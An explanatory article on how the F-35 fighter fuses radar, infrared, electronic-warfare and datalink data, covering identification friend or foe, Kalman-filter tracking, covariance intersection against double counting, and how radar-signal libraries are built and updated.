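# AI decision support in fighter aircraft: sensor fusion, threat detection and the limits of automated data analysis

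## What must a fighter pilot know, and which sensors supply it?

Decision support in a fighter aircraft is software that combines the output of radar, infrared cameras, radio receivers and datalinks into one picture of the surrounding air and ground, and labels the objects in it for the pilot. The F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, is the best-documented example. Most of its software does conventional estimation and matches signals against libraries of known ones. Machine learning is a recent addition. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced the first flight in which a trained model identified an object and showed the result on an F-35 pilot's display. The US government classifies much of the performance data, so outsiders rely heavily on manufacturers' descriptions, a few official reports and general physics.

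A pilot fighting beyond visual range first sees the other aircraft as a symbol on a screen. The pilot must then establish whether something is there, where it is going and what it is. In Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020), a former F-15E flyer who by then worked for the electronics firm Raytheon described the usual sequence. The crew starts with information from other platforms because the target is beyond the range of its own radar. As the distance closes, the crew switches to its own radar and then turns on the radio system that checks whether the target is friendly.

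### Detection, tracking and identification

Detection means deciding that a signal comes from a real object and not from noise or clutter. Tracking links detections over time into a track, the software's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity.

Identification takes longer to define because it involves a series of increasingly narrow questions. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) gives the example of a soldier looking at a blob in a thermal sight. The blob may be a warm rock or a vehicle, the vehicle may be a truck or a tank, and a foreign-built tank may belong to an ally. Similarly, a pilot may know an aircraft's exact type but not whose it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides but flew some of the same types of French-made aircraft.

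*JP 3-01*, the US military's joint manual on air and missile defence, uses the term combat identification only for a characterisation accurate enough "to support an engagement decision". The accuracy required depends on the situation and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out what must be established before a weapon may be used. A newer edition, published in 2023, changes only one word of the definition ("attaining" became "achieving"), according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

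Of the three tasks, identification has long limited pilots the most. *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft*, a 1982 report by GAO, the congressional auditor, found that American fighters could not make full use of their long-range missiles. Crews frequently had to fly close enough to recognise a target by eye, which exposed them to its fire.

### Five sensor systems and two datalinks

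*F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), by the manufacturer's engineers, is the fullest public description of the F-35's equipment. It lists functions and components in some detail but gives almost no detection ranges or error rates.

The AN/APG-81 radar transmits radio pulses through the nose of the aircraft and receives the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the angle. Skaff (2013), the principal engineer for the F-35's cockpit interface, rated radar range as very accurate and radar angles as only fair. Radar also works through rain that would stop infrared. Because it transmits, an enemy receiver may detect it. The designers added features to make detection less likely, and a passive mode in which the radar only receives.

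An ordinary radar echo reveals little about an aircraft's identity. A pulse lasting a microsecond is about 300 metres long, so a conventional radar shows an aircraft as a blob. The Office of Technology Assessment described ways round this in a companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. One uses the characteristic pattern of frequency shifts that a jet engine's spinning blades produce in the echo. This pattern identifies only the engine, and very different aircraft can share an engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. The method also needs a suitable viewing angle. Lemons and colleagues list identification among the AN/APG-81's functions without explaining how it works. The radar's maker, Northrop Grumman, claims in its marketing document *AN/APG-81 Active Electronically Scanned Array (AESA) Fire Control Radar* that a pilot can detect, identify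 and shoot several aircraft before any of them detects the F-35, but gives no test data.

The head of the F-35 programme confirmed at a Senate hearing on 23 June 2026 that the Marine Corps had accepted six new aircraft without radars (Wolfe, 2026, *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*). The aircraft lack radars because the successor radar, the AN/APG-85, is late; its first production lot is due in 2028, according to TWZ's *It's Official*. In February, the US Air Force said that its own aircraft from production lot 17 were arriving with the older AN/APG-81, and that plans for the new radar and its capabilities were classified (TWZ, *Air Force Now Denies Receiving F-35s Without Radars*).

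The F-35's AN/ASQ-239 electronic warfare system detects, identifies, locates and counters emitters, which are sources of radio signals such as air-defence radars. Six sets of antennas feed twelve wideband receivers, which measure the properties of each incoming pulse. The system compares these measurements with the mission data file, a library of known signals carried on the aircraft. It can detect and identify emitters without transmitting, so it does not reveal the F-35's position, but it cannot detect an aircraft that keeps its radar and radios off. The antenna arrays measure direction only in azimuth (left to right), and there are no separate arrays for elevation. In 2018 they also covered only portions of two frequency bands, with space reserved for a third. The distance to an emitter is harder to measure than its bearing, but several F-35s can pool their measurements to calculate it.

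Two systems work in the infrared. The AN/AAQ-40 targeting system has a heat-sensitive camera, with a narrow view for targeting and a wide one for searching for aircraft, and a laser that can measure range. Skaff described infrared search sensors of this kind as extremely accurate in angle but poor at measuring range, or unable to measure it at all, which is why the F-35 points its radar along the same line to measure the distance. The AN/AAQ-37 has six fixed cameras, each covering 95 degrees, whose overlapping views cover every direction around the aircraft. It is mainly used for missile warning, but it also reports where a surface-to-air missile came from, tracks aircraft, and feeds a night view to the pilot's helmet. A single camera of this kind gives an object's direction and brightness, and its wide view shows distant objects in less detail than a telescope would.

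The F-35's AN/ASQ-242 suite handles communications, navigation and identification. Its inertial sensors and GPS receiver establish the aircraft's position and attitude, which the aircraft needs to place other objects on a map. The suite also contains the equipment for identification friend or foe (IFF), which uses a coded radio signal and reply.

The remaining information comes from outside the aircraft, over data links. The Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) connects F-35s flying together. It carries each track's position and motion, its identification features, and its covariance, which is the software's estimate of how uncertain the position and velocity are. Link 16 is the older military network through which the F-35 exchanges tracks with other kinds of aircraft, ships and ground units. Both links extend the pilot's view far beyond the range of the aircraft's own sensors, but neither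 is a sensor, so a report received over them is only as good as the measurement someone else made. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about artillery crews, who fire on a forward observer's word and cannot check it.

### Why silence does not prove an enemy

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends a coded query towards a radar contact. If the contact carries a working transponder with the right codes, the transponder replies automatically, and the interrogator uses the reply's direction to match it to the contact. The Mark XII system of the Cold War sent queries at 1.03 gigahertz and received replies at 1.09 gigahertz. In its secure mode, the query contained up to 32 encrypted pulses, and transponders did not reply to any query that failed verification.

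A valid reply is therefore good evidence that the contact is friendly, but a pilot can infer much less from the lack of one. The contact may be an airliner, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed or has the wrong codes. Jamming may have drowned out the exchange. A friendly pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several pilots who flew in Vietnam told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so on entering enemy airspace because they feared that a query would trigger a reply and reveal their position.

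The probability that an aircraft that fails to reply is hostile depends on the proportion of hostile aircraft in the area. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the US missile-defence planning staff, used invented figures in which 40% of friends and 90% of hostiles fail to reply. At those rates, if 90 of 100 aircraft are friendly, 36 friends and 9 hostiles will fail to reply, so a silent aircraft is four times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. If there were equal numbers of friends and hostiles, a silent aircraft would be more than twice as likely to be an enemy as a friend.

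The current standard, Mode 5, removes some of the reasons a friendly transponder might not reply. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, in the fiscal year 2014 report of the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), describes stronger encryption and a last-chance query that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon. Transponders answer this query even on standby. Mode 5 still identifies only friends that carry the equipment. In a 2013 joint exercise, some command systems also could not pass their Mode 5 identifications directly over the Link 16 datalink, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard.

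### Misses and false alarms

Designers set a threshold in every detector to separate weak signals from noise. Lowering it catches more faint targets but also raises more false alarms. The table uses invented numbers for a sensor that examines 1,000 patches of sky, 20 of which contain an aircraft.

| Threshold | Aircraft detected | Aircraft missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
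| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| High | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Choosing the right row requires weighing the consequences of each error as well as the numbers. For missile warning, a miss can mean the loss of the aircraft, which is a reason to set a low threshold, but a pilot who gets six alarms for every real one will not find that setting very useful either. Lemons and colleagues list a low false-alarm rate as a design aim for the F-35's targeting system but publish no figure for it.

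Identification also involves a trade-off between two errors, calling a friend hostile and calling a hostile friendly. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares how two kinds of air defence handle it. Fighters protecting an aircraft carrier treat an unknown aircraft approaching the ship as hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through could disable the carrier. Fighters defending a wide area with more defences behind them can let an unknown aircraft pass, so they wait for positive evidence that it is an enemy.

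Ralston formalized the trade-off between identifying enemies and mistaking friends for them. His imaginary system has four sources of identification. IFF has two possible outputs and the other three sources have three each, which makes 54 combinations. A complete rule states, for each combination, whether to declare the target hostile. There are about 10 to the power of 16 such rules, almost all of them pointless. To find the sensible ones, Ralston's method ranks the combinations by the probability that a hostile aircraft would produce them divided by the probability that a friend would. The sensible rules declare "hostile" on only the top combination, the top two, the top three, and so on, which leaves 55 rules including "never" and "always". Each step down the list correctly identifies more enemies but also declares more friends hostile. No other rule using the same sensors does better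 on both counts, so improving both requires better or additional sensors. The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that someone has measured their error rates. Ralston acknowledged that the first assumption can fail, for instance when a report on a command network relies on an earlier identification attempt with a similar sensor.

### Rules, libraries and trained classifiers

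Software can identify a target from measurements in several ways, and press accounts often call all of them "AI". The oldest is the hand-written rule. One of Ralston's examples permits an engagement only if a visual sighting or radar recognition indicates that the target is hostile, and neither IFF nor the command network indicates that it is friendly. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it gave its answer, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of.

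Library matching compares a measurement with stored descriptions and picks the closest. The F-35's electronic warfare system uses this method to identify a radar from its pulses. The quality of the result depends on the library. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that identifying aircraft by detailed radar echoes would require a library covering every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle, because a side view looks nothing like a head-on one.

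Designers train a classifier on labelled examples, such as thousands of radar or infrared measurements, each marked with the type of aircraft that produced it. A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model tends to give the correct label a high score. Nobody writes down what distinguishes one type from another. For each new measurement, the trained classifier produces a score for every class in its training data, perhaps 0.85 for one fighter, 0.10 for a second and 0.05 for an airliner. Designers often present the top score as the model's confidence.

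That figure comes from the same calculation and is not guaranteed to be right. It can be trusted only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of the answers given at 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be right. A simple classifier also has to divide its scores among the classes it was trained on. If an aircraft's type was not in the training examples, the classifier will still assign it to one of the types that were, sometimes with a high score, unless its designers have added an "unknown" option.

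### From separate displays to one picture

Automation came to the cockpit because crews had more data than they could handle. Lemons and colleagues recall that on earlier fighters, the pilot spent minutes of an intercept setting up radar scans and adjusting tilt, gain and refresh rate by hand, while watching several displays. Skaff described the work of the second crew member in the back seat of an F-15E, who had separate screens for radar, electronic warfare and the datalink. He scanned all three, built a picture in his head and described it to the pilot. The four back-seaters in a formation then compared pictures by radio. By Skaff's account, experienced officers did this extremely well, but it took hundreds of hours to learn.

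Putting everything on one screen did not solve the problem, because each sensor drew its own symbol for the same aircraft and the display filled with duplicates. Skaff recalled flying an F-16 against fighters that had just received a new datalink and showed every track on top of the radar picture. Their pilots stared at the screens, forgot about the fight outside the canopy, and lost. This is one engineer's anecdote, and his employer sells the alternative, but it illustrates how extra information can leave a pilot worse off.

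The F-35 has only one seat, and its designers gave the work of a second crew member to the fusion engine, the software module that merges reports on the same object into one track and assigns tasks to the sensors. The pilot sees a single map that marks foes with red diamonds, friends with green circles and suspects with yellow squares.

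## How does the F-35 combine its sensors into one picture?

The F-35's fusion engine works in a loop. The sensors and datalinks send reports, and the software adds each report to a track, checks the tracks for gaps and directs the sensors to fill them. Lemons and colleagues describe these steps but give no formulas. Tracking software commonly uses some form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. The textbook version is enough to show how a combined picture forms and how it can go wrong.

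### One report's path through the fusion engine

When the radar detects an object, its report goes to one of two software modules, one for objects in the air and one for objects on the surface. If the object could be either, the report goes to both.

The module first works out whether the report belongs to an existing track or a new one, a step called data association. It then updates three parts of the track. The first is the position and velocity, with their covariance. The second is the identity, which consists of a friendly or hostile affiliation, a class and a type, with a confidence attached (the next section explains how the software determines the identity). The third is the track's status under the rules of engagement. The pilot can program a rule into the aircraft, and the software checks whether the evidence on each track satisfies it.

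The updated track goes into a shared track file. The fusion engine sends its results to the cockpit display, the weapons and the countermeasures, so an error in a track can affect all three.

About once a second, the software ranks the tracks by priority and checks whether each one meets its requirements for accuracy and completeness. If a track falls short, the software sends a description of the missing information to a third module, the sensor scheduler. The scheduler chooses a sensor and an operating mode, and the sensor takes new measurements and returns them as reports.

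Two fighters closing head-on at a combined 600 metres per second get 600 metres nearer between the one-second checks. Reports can still update the tracks during that second, because the interval only limits how often the software reconsiders what to look for.

### Matching a report to a track

A new report rarely agrees exactly with the track it belongs to. The aircraft has moved since the last report, and both the track and the measurement contain errors. The software therefore begins by moving the track forward to the time of the report. The simplest method assumes that the aircraft has flown straight on at the same speed, and enlarges the covariance in case it has not. The software then calculates how far the report lies from this prediction, measured in units of the expected error:

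d² = (z − Hx)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The association distance |
| z | The new measurement, such as an angle or a range |
| x | The track's predicted position and velocity |
| H | A matrix that converts the prediction into the reading the sensor should give; for an infrared camera it keeps the direction and drops the range |
| P | The covariance of the prediction |
| R | The covariance of the sensor's measurement error |
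| S | HPHᵀ + R, the combined uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement |

The superscript T means that the rows and columns of a matrix are swapped. The superscript −1 means the inverse of a matrix, and multiplying by it is the equivalent of division. For a single measurement, the formula divides the gap between the measured and predicted values by the standard deviation and squares the result. A small d² means ordinary errors could explain the gap.

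Suppose two aircraft are flying side by side, 200 metres apart and 50 kilometres from the F-35. The software has a track on each, and a new report arrives that falls exactly on the right-hand track. The software has to work out whether the left-hand aircraft could have produced the report.

A total angular error of 5 milliradians (about 0.3 degrees), from the sensor and the prediction together, equals 250 metres at 50 kilometres. The left-hand track is 200 metres from the report, or 0.8 standard deviations, so d² is 0.64 and the left-hand aircraft is still a plausible source. If the total error is 1 milliradian, it equals only 50 metres at that range. The left-hand track is then four standard deviations away, d² is 16, and the software can rule it out.

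Designers set a limit on d², and the software considers only tracks within that limit. For a single measurement whose errors follow a bell curve, a limit of 9 (three standard deviations) keeps 99.7% of correct matches. The simplest rule then picks the nearest remaining track. If all the error in the example comes from the new report, this rule picks the wrong aircraft about 34% of the time at 5 milliradians and 2% at 1 milliradian.

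Setting the limit involves a trade-off similar to setting a detection threshold. If the limit is too wide, the software may combine reports from two aircraft into one track, and the pilot sees one symbol instead of two. If it is too narrow, the software starts a second track for an aircraft it is already following. Lemons and colleagues describe keeping duplicates off the display as a design challenge. The developers worked on reducing display clutter in the last few software builds of the F-35's development phase.

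A different kind of measurement can often separate two aircraft that one sensor cannot. Suppose one of the pair is also 300 metres farther away and the range error is 50 metres. If the errors in range and angle are independent, the range difference adds (300/50)², or 36, to d², raising it from 0.64 to 36.64 even with the poorer angle measurement.

Clues to an object's identity can also help determine whether two tracks belong to the same object. *Data Fusion Processing for the Multi-Spectral Sensor Surveillance System (M4S)* (Barker, Mori and colleagues, 1998) described a Raytheon design for a surveillance aircraft that used tables of which sensor features could plausibly occur together on one object. If the features on two tracks could not belong to the same object, that was a reason to keep the tracks separate, however close together they were.

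Sometimes the available data cannot settle the question, so the software has to keep several hypotheses open until more data arrive. Mitchell and Schuck (2024) wrote in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that fusion at this level generally requires this. Both work for Lockheed Martin, but they were writing about fusion in general. Lemons and colleagues do not say whether the F-35 keeps several hypotheses open, or what limit it uses to accept a match. The methods described so far all use conventional calculation; a later section covers trained models that do the same job.

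### Updating the track

Once the software has matched a report to a track, it combines the two. The Kalman filter does this in three lines:

K = PHᵀS⁻¹

new x = x + K(z − Hx)

new P = (I − KH)P

K is the Kalman gain, which sets how far the track moves towards the new measurement. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The other symbols are the same as before.

Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft is 40,000 metres away, with an error of 300 metres, and the radar measures 40,300 metres, with an error of 100 metres. The gain is 300² / (300² + 100²), or 0.9. The track therefore moves nine-tenths of the way towards the measurement, to 40,270 metres. Its error falls to 95 metres, slightly less than the radar's.

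The filter handles different sensors in the same way. An infrared camera with an angular error of half a milliradian can locate the side-to-side position of an aircraft 50 kilometres away to within 25 metres, and the radar supplies the distance. Skaff calls the result a "best features" solution because each sensor contributes mainly what it measures well.

The measured value, z, does not appear in the formula for the new covariance, so in the textbook filter the stated error shrinks by the same amount whether the measurement is close to the prediction or far from it. It shrinks even if the report came from the wrong aircraft, so a bad match moves the track towards the wrong place while making it look more accurate. Designers can check for this by monitoring d² over time, since a run of large values suggests that the stated errors are too small.

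### Choosing where to point the sensors

The same property of the formula makes automatic sensor tasking easier. The software can calculate how much a measurement would reduce a track's uncertainty before the sensor takes it. If the radar can measure range to within 30 metres, for example, one measurement would reduce a range error of 300 metres to about 30 metres, but an error of 50 metres only to about 26 metres.

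The radar should look at the first track if only accuracy matters, but the second aircraft may be much closer, and the pilot may have to decide about it within seconds. The sensors also have to keep searching, because a radar that spends all its time on known aircraft will not find new ones. *Sensor Management for Fighter Applications* (US Air Force Research Laboratory, 2006) summarises a research project that ran from 1993 to 2004 and used measures of information to balance such needs.

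The F-35's scheduler balances filling gaps in existing tracks against the need to search, and it issues commands without waiting for the pilot. According to Aviation Today's report on a talk by Thomas Frey, one of Lemons's co-authors, the system automatically gives nearby targets high priority, and pilots can ask it to focus on particular targets or information.

Lemons and colleagues do not explain how the scheduler accounts for the risk that an enemy will detect the radar. A formula based only on track accuracy leaves out that risk.

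### Frey's example of 35 aircraft

In his talk at an aerospace conference in Atlanta in June 2018, Frey, who was Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion, gave an example in which 35 aircraft are near an F-35. The infrared sensor might detect all of them, but it gives only their directions and cannot tell friend from foe. The electronic warfare system can detect 22, and six are within the radar's field of view. Other aircraft and ground units send their own data. The fusion engine combines all this into one picture that shows where all 35 aircraft are and which are foes. The system gives each determination a percentage confidence.

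Frey's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a test, but they show how much an F-35 may depend on other aircraft. Even if the radar and the electronic warfare system had no detections in common, they would cover only 28 of the 35 aircraft, leaving at least seven with only an infrared direction. The scheduler can point the radar at any of these that are ahead of the F-35. For the rest, the quickest way to get a distance is to use another aircraft that sees the same object from a different angle.

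This method, triangulation, is more accurate when the two observers are farther apart. Suppose two F-35s are 20 kilometres apart and each measures the direction of an object 50 kilometres away to within 1 milliradian. They can calculate its distance to within roughly 180 metres. If they are only 2 kilometres apart, their lines of sight are nearly parallel and the error grows to about 1.8 kilometres.

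Triangulation also makes data association harder. If two F-35s each measure the directions to the same 35 aircraft, the lines on a flat map can cross at up to 1,225 points (35 × 35), but only 35 of these are aircraft. Elevation angles and a third observer can each rule out many of the false crossings, but the software has to decide which directions belong to the same aircraft before it can calculate any distances.

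### Counting the same evidence twice

When aircraft exchange estimates, the same measurement can reach a fusion engine by more than one route. Counting it twice makes a track look more accurate than it is.

Suppose two aircraft independently estimate an object's position along one line, each with an error of 10 metres. The usual rule for combining independent estimates adds the inverses of their covariances:

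P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

P₁ and P₂ are the covariances of the two estimates, and P is the covariance of the result. Each estimate has a variance of 10², or 100. The inverses add to 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so the combined variance is 50 and the error is √50, or about 7.1 metres. The improvement is real because independent errors partly cancel out.

If the second estimate is only a copy of the first that has come back through the network, averaging the two changes nothing. The true error is still 10 metres, but the formula gives 7.1 metres.

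Repeated exchanges make this much worse. In a simple example, the two aircraft each measure the object once. They then swap their latest estimates every second, and each combines the other's estimate with its own as though it were new. After the first exchange, both have a stated error of 7.1 metres, which is correct. After the second, the stated error is 5 metres. After the tenth, it is 0.3 metres, although neither aircraft has measured again and the true error is still 7.1 metres.

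A track in this state barely responds to new measurements. If a measurement has an error of 10 metres, the Kalman gain is about 0.001, so the track moves only a thousandth of the way towards it. If the object turns, the track will continue almost straight.

Covariance intersection is a way of combining estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. Its formula looks almost the same as the usual one:

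P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, x is the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make the resulting covariance as small as possible. The two weights add up to 1, so the method never gives both estimates full weight. If each estimate has a variance of 100, the result also has a variance of 100, whatever the weight, and the stated error stays at 10 metres.

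The table compares both rules using two equally weighted estimates, each with a 10-metre error. In the middle row, the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Relationship between the estimates | True error of the result | Error stated by the usual rule | Error stated by covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.1 m | 7.1 m | 10 m |
| Partly shared | 8.7 m | 7.1 m | 10 m |
| Second is a copy of the first | 10 m | 7.1 m | 10 m |

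The top row shows the drawback of this safety. If the estimates really are independent, covariance intersection overstates the error and may even discard information. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of two one-dimensional estimates with variances of 1 and 4, where the method gives all the weight to the estimate with variance 1.

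The larger stated error from covariance intersection matters less when the estimates are accurate in different directions, as they often are when aircraft view an object from different sides. Suppose one aircraft knows the object's position to within 10 metres from east to west but only 100 metres from north to south, and a second aircraft has the opposite errors. Covariance intersection gives a stated error of about 14 metres in both directions. If the two estimates were known to be independent, the usual rule would give about 10 metres, but both results are far better than the 100-metre error each aircraft has in one direction.

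Forsling and colleagues also simulated a tracker counting evidence twice. A car and a truck exchanged estimates as they tracked a van turning left at a road junction. With the usual rule, the car's estimate was fairly good at first, but its stated error then became too small and the track overshot the turn. The track did not overshoot with covariance intersection. They showed only one simulated run but described the result as typical. *Decentralized State Estimation In A Dimension-Reduced Linear Regression* (2022) reports many random runs with three trackers and one target, in which the usual rule never gave a covariance large enough to cover the actual error.

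Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. The proof does not extend to three or more estimates, which matters because fighters often fly in fours.

If it is known exactly how the errors are related, the software can do better than covariance intersection, but it must then keep a record of what each pair of estimates has in common. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that this effort often outweighs the gain.

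### Passing on only first-hand data

The F-35 deals with double counting mainly by limiting what it sends. According to Aviation Today's account of Frey's talk, Tier 1 is the data an F-35 has measured with its own sensors, and Tier 3 is the combined picture, which adds everything it has received from others. The F-35 transmits only Tier 1 and keeps Tier 3 for its own use. Frey called the received data "rumors". The account does not define Tier 2.

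Suppose that, of three F-35s (A, B and C), only A can detect an object. A sends its track of the object to B and C. If B then sent its combined picture to C, C would receive A's evidence a second time, as if B had also detected the object. Under the Tier 1 rule, B sends nothing about the object because B has not measured it, so C counts A's evidence only once.

A possible drawback of the rule is that if C loses its link to A, B cannot fill the gap by sending its combined picture. A network could still pass on A's original report with A's name attached, because the label would let C recognise and discard any duplicates. Neither Lemons and colleagues nor Aviation Today says whether the F-35's MADL datalink does this.

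Even if aircraft send only first-hand data, their reports are not all independent, because MADL carries tracks, and a track is a running summary of many measurements. If A sends its track every second, each message contains most of the evidence in the previous one, so the receiver must not count each message as entirely new evidence.

One solution is to send only what has changed. Barker and colleagues had each sensor pass on "tracklets", short pieces of track that are statistically independent. In a similar example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, two drones track the same object, and once a second each sends only the information gained from its latest update. The receiver can then safely add the pieces together. Lemons and colleagues do not say whether F-35s subtract old information, use covariance intersection or do something else.

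Forsling and colleagues describe two other reasons why estimates can share errors. One is that both trackers make the same assumption about how the object moves. If two F-35s each assume that an aircraft is flying straight and it suddenly turns, both tracks will be wrong in the same direction, even if the F-35s have never exchanged data. The other is interference between the sensors. Both problems remain when aircraft send only their own measurements.

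The same caution applies to identity. Two F-35s that carry the same mission data file may misidentify the same radar signal in the same way. Their agreement would then add little evidence, even though each aircraft detected the signal itself.

The Tier 1 rule also covers only what F-35s send, and the tracks an F-35 receives over Link 16 may already combine several sources. Greg Lemons told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves so much room for interpretation that the receiving software can mishandle a message sent in good faith. During development, his team flew with a receiving unit to see what other aircraft would get from the F-35.

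Skaff wrote in 2013 that the aircraft exchange "fusion contents", from which each builds its own picture, and that a fusion engine can use another aircraft's fusion results. Frey later wrote, more specifically, that each aircraft transmits only its own measurements. Skaff also wrote that all the pilots see the same picture, which can be true only if all their fusion engines receive the same data. When a link drops out or a message arrives late, two F-35s in the same formation may show different pictures.

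### What the pilot gains and what fusion hides

Skaff uses "correlation" for the older approach, in which several sensors share one display. Some fighters that use this approach also match tracks that appear to belong to the same aircraft, which reduces duplicate symbols, but the pilot still has to control the sensors.

Full fusion goes further and calculates a new track from all the matched reports. The result can be more accurate than any of its sources, as in the example where two 100-metre errors became errors of about 10 metres. A simple overlay would leave the pilot to combine the reports by eye. The fused track can also continue when one sensor loses sight of the aircraft or is jammed. Skaff wrote that if an enemy defeats a sensor, the fusion engine will exclude its data and use another source. To do this, the software must detect the problem, which is easier if the sensor goes blank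 than if it produces believable but false readings.

Lockheed Martin staff say the biggest gain is time. In a 2018 interview with the defence writer Robbin Laird, company test pilot Scott McLaren described a hypothetical ten-minute engagement. He said an F-16 pilot would need almost all of that time to build a good mental picture from separate displays, while the F-35 would present the picture in less than a minute. McLaren had flown both aircraft and was well placed to compare them, but he worked for the F-35's manufacturer and gave no measured times. His comparison also does not cover how often either picture is right.

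Mitchell and Schuck list several established measures for judging such a picture. Two of them are completeness, meaning that all the available information has gone into the track, and clarity, meaning that there are no spurious tracks or conflicting identifications. An overlay of every sensor's symbols may be complete but is rarely clear. Fusion improves clarity, partly by resolving conflicts between sensor readings before the pilot sees them.

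Disagreements between sensors can be useful. If a radar symbol and a datalink symbol drift apart on an older display, the pilot can see that one of them may be wrong, or that there may be two aircraft. Once the software has merged them, the pilot sees only one symbol. Similarly, an identification with 70% confidence might come from one weak sensor reading or from two strong ones that conflict. A weak reading may only need a closer look, but conflicting readings may mean that the software has merged two different aircraft, which the pilot would want to know before firing.

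SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012) reports concerns that test pilots would struggle to test one sensor alone because the other sensors would also contribute. The engineers therefore added controls that let a pilot select a single sensor. Lemons and colleagues do not say how much of a track's history a pilot can call up in combat, or whether the pilot would have time to look at it.

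Fusion engines also work best under the conditions their designers expected. Mitchell and Schuck explain that engineers tune a fighter's fusion engine to its own sensors and to the kinds of aircraft it has to engage. The engine may perform extremely well on those and work poorly, or fail completely, on other data. Mitchell and Schuck also repeat an older warning from the field that later processing cannot repair earlier errors. If the radar gives a false range or the library contains the wrong signal, the fusion engine may be able to give the faulty data less weight, but only if it has other evidence to compare with that data.

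## How does the aircraft decide what it has detected and how dangerous it is?

The F-35 recognises radars mainly by looking up their signals in the mission data file, the library loaded before flight. The software has to weigh the result alongside IFF replies, radar measurements and reports from other aircraft before it can label a track. Even a correct label is not enough to judge how urgent the danger is, because that also depends on distance, speed and weapons.

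### Looking up a radar signal

The receiver measures four main properties of a signal: its frequency, the length of each pulse, the spacing between pulses, and the scan pattern, which is the rhythm in which the signal strengthens and fades as the radar's beam sweeps past. Many radars vary their pulses, so a single figure for each property may not describe them. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016), a Canadian study of identifying ships and other targets, assumes a receiver that reports the highest and lowest values of frequency, pulse length and spacing, plus the signal's strength.

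The table compares an invented signal with three invented library entries.

| | Frequency | Pulse length | Pulse spacing | Scan pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received signal | 9.4 GHz | 0.8 µs | 500 µs | One sweep every 2.5 s |
| Ship's navigation radar | 9.3–9.5 GHz | 0.1–1 µs | 300–1,500 µs | One sweep every 2–3 s |
| Missile-guidance radar | 9.0–9.9 GHz | 0.5–1 µs | 200–600 µs | Steady beam on the target |
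| Long-range search radar | 2.8–3.1 GHz | 5–20 µs | 2,000–4,000 µs | One sweep every 10 s |

The frequency rules out the search radar. The other two entries fit the frequency, pulse length and spacing, and only the scan pattern shows that the navigation radar is the better match. The receiver needs at least 2.5 seconds to measure that pattern, because the beam has to come round again. Until then the software can report both candidates or choose one, and a wrong choice would either alarm the pilot needlessly or hide a missile site.

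A match identifies the radar, but a fishing boat and a warship can carry the same navigation radar. To identify the vehicle, the software also needs data on which types of vehicle carry which radars and how those types move.

Radar crews can also change the signal the receiver picks up. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, notes that a radar's basic signature changes with its mode and wavelength. A library may therefore need several entries for one radar, and it can only include modes someone has already recorded or predicted.

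### Who writes the library and how long it takes

The US military develops its F-35 library at the United States Reprogramming Laboratory. The 513th Electronic Warfare Squadron leads the laboratory's operations from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *513th Electronic Warfare Squadron Emblem* describes the laboratory as a joint enterprise of the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps.

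Colonel Larry Fenner, the wing's commander, explained the process in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. After F-35s and other aircraft land, their units send the sensor data to reprogramming centres in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and, if the change is significant enough, rewrite the file and send it out. Fenner wanted software to do the first step, picking out unfamiliar signals from the recordings, but at a trade show in December 2024 he said he had not yet seen a product that convinced him.

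How long this takes depends partly on how much of the file has to change. In 2017, the laboratory began building files for Block 3F, a new version of the F-35's software. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from that fiscal year, expected a fully verified set to take 12 to 15 months, and criticised the laboratory's cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. Fenner said reprogramming had historically happened perhaps once or twice a year.

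By 2024, a mission data file normally took three months to produce, according to the US Navy account *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (NAVAIR, 2024). When the Navy sent the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* and its Marine Corps F-35 squadron to the Middle East earlier than planned, a Navy team finished a file for the region in six weeks, with more than 100 intelligence updates and design features. The file still reached the squadron two weeks after the squadron had arrived.

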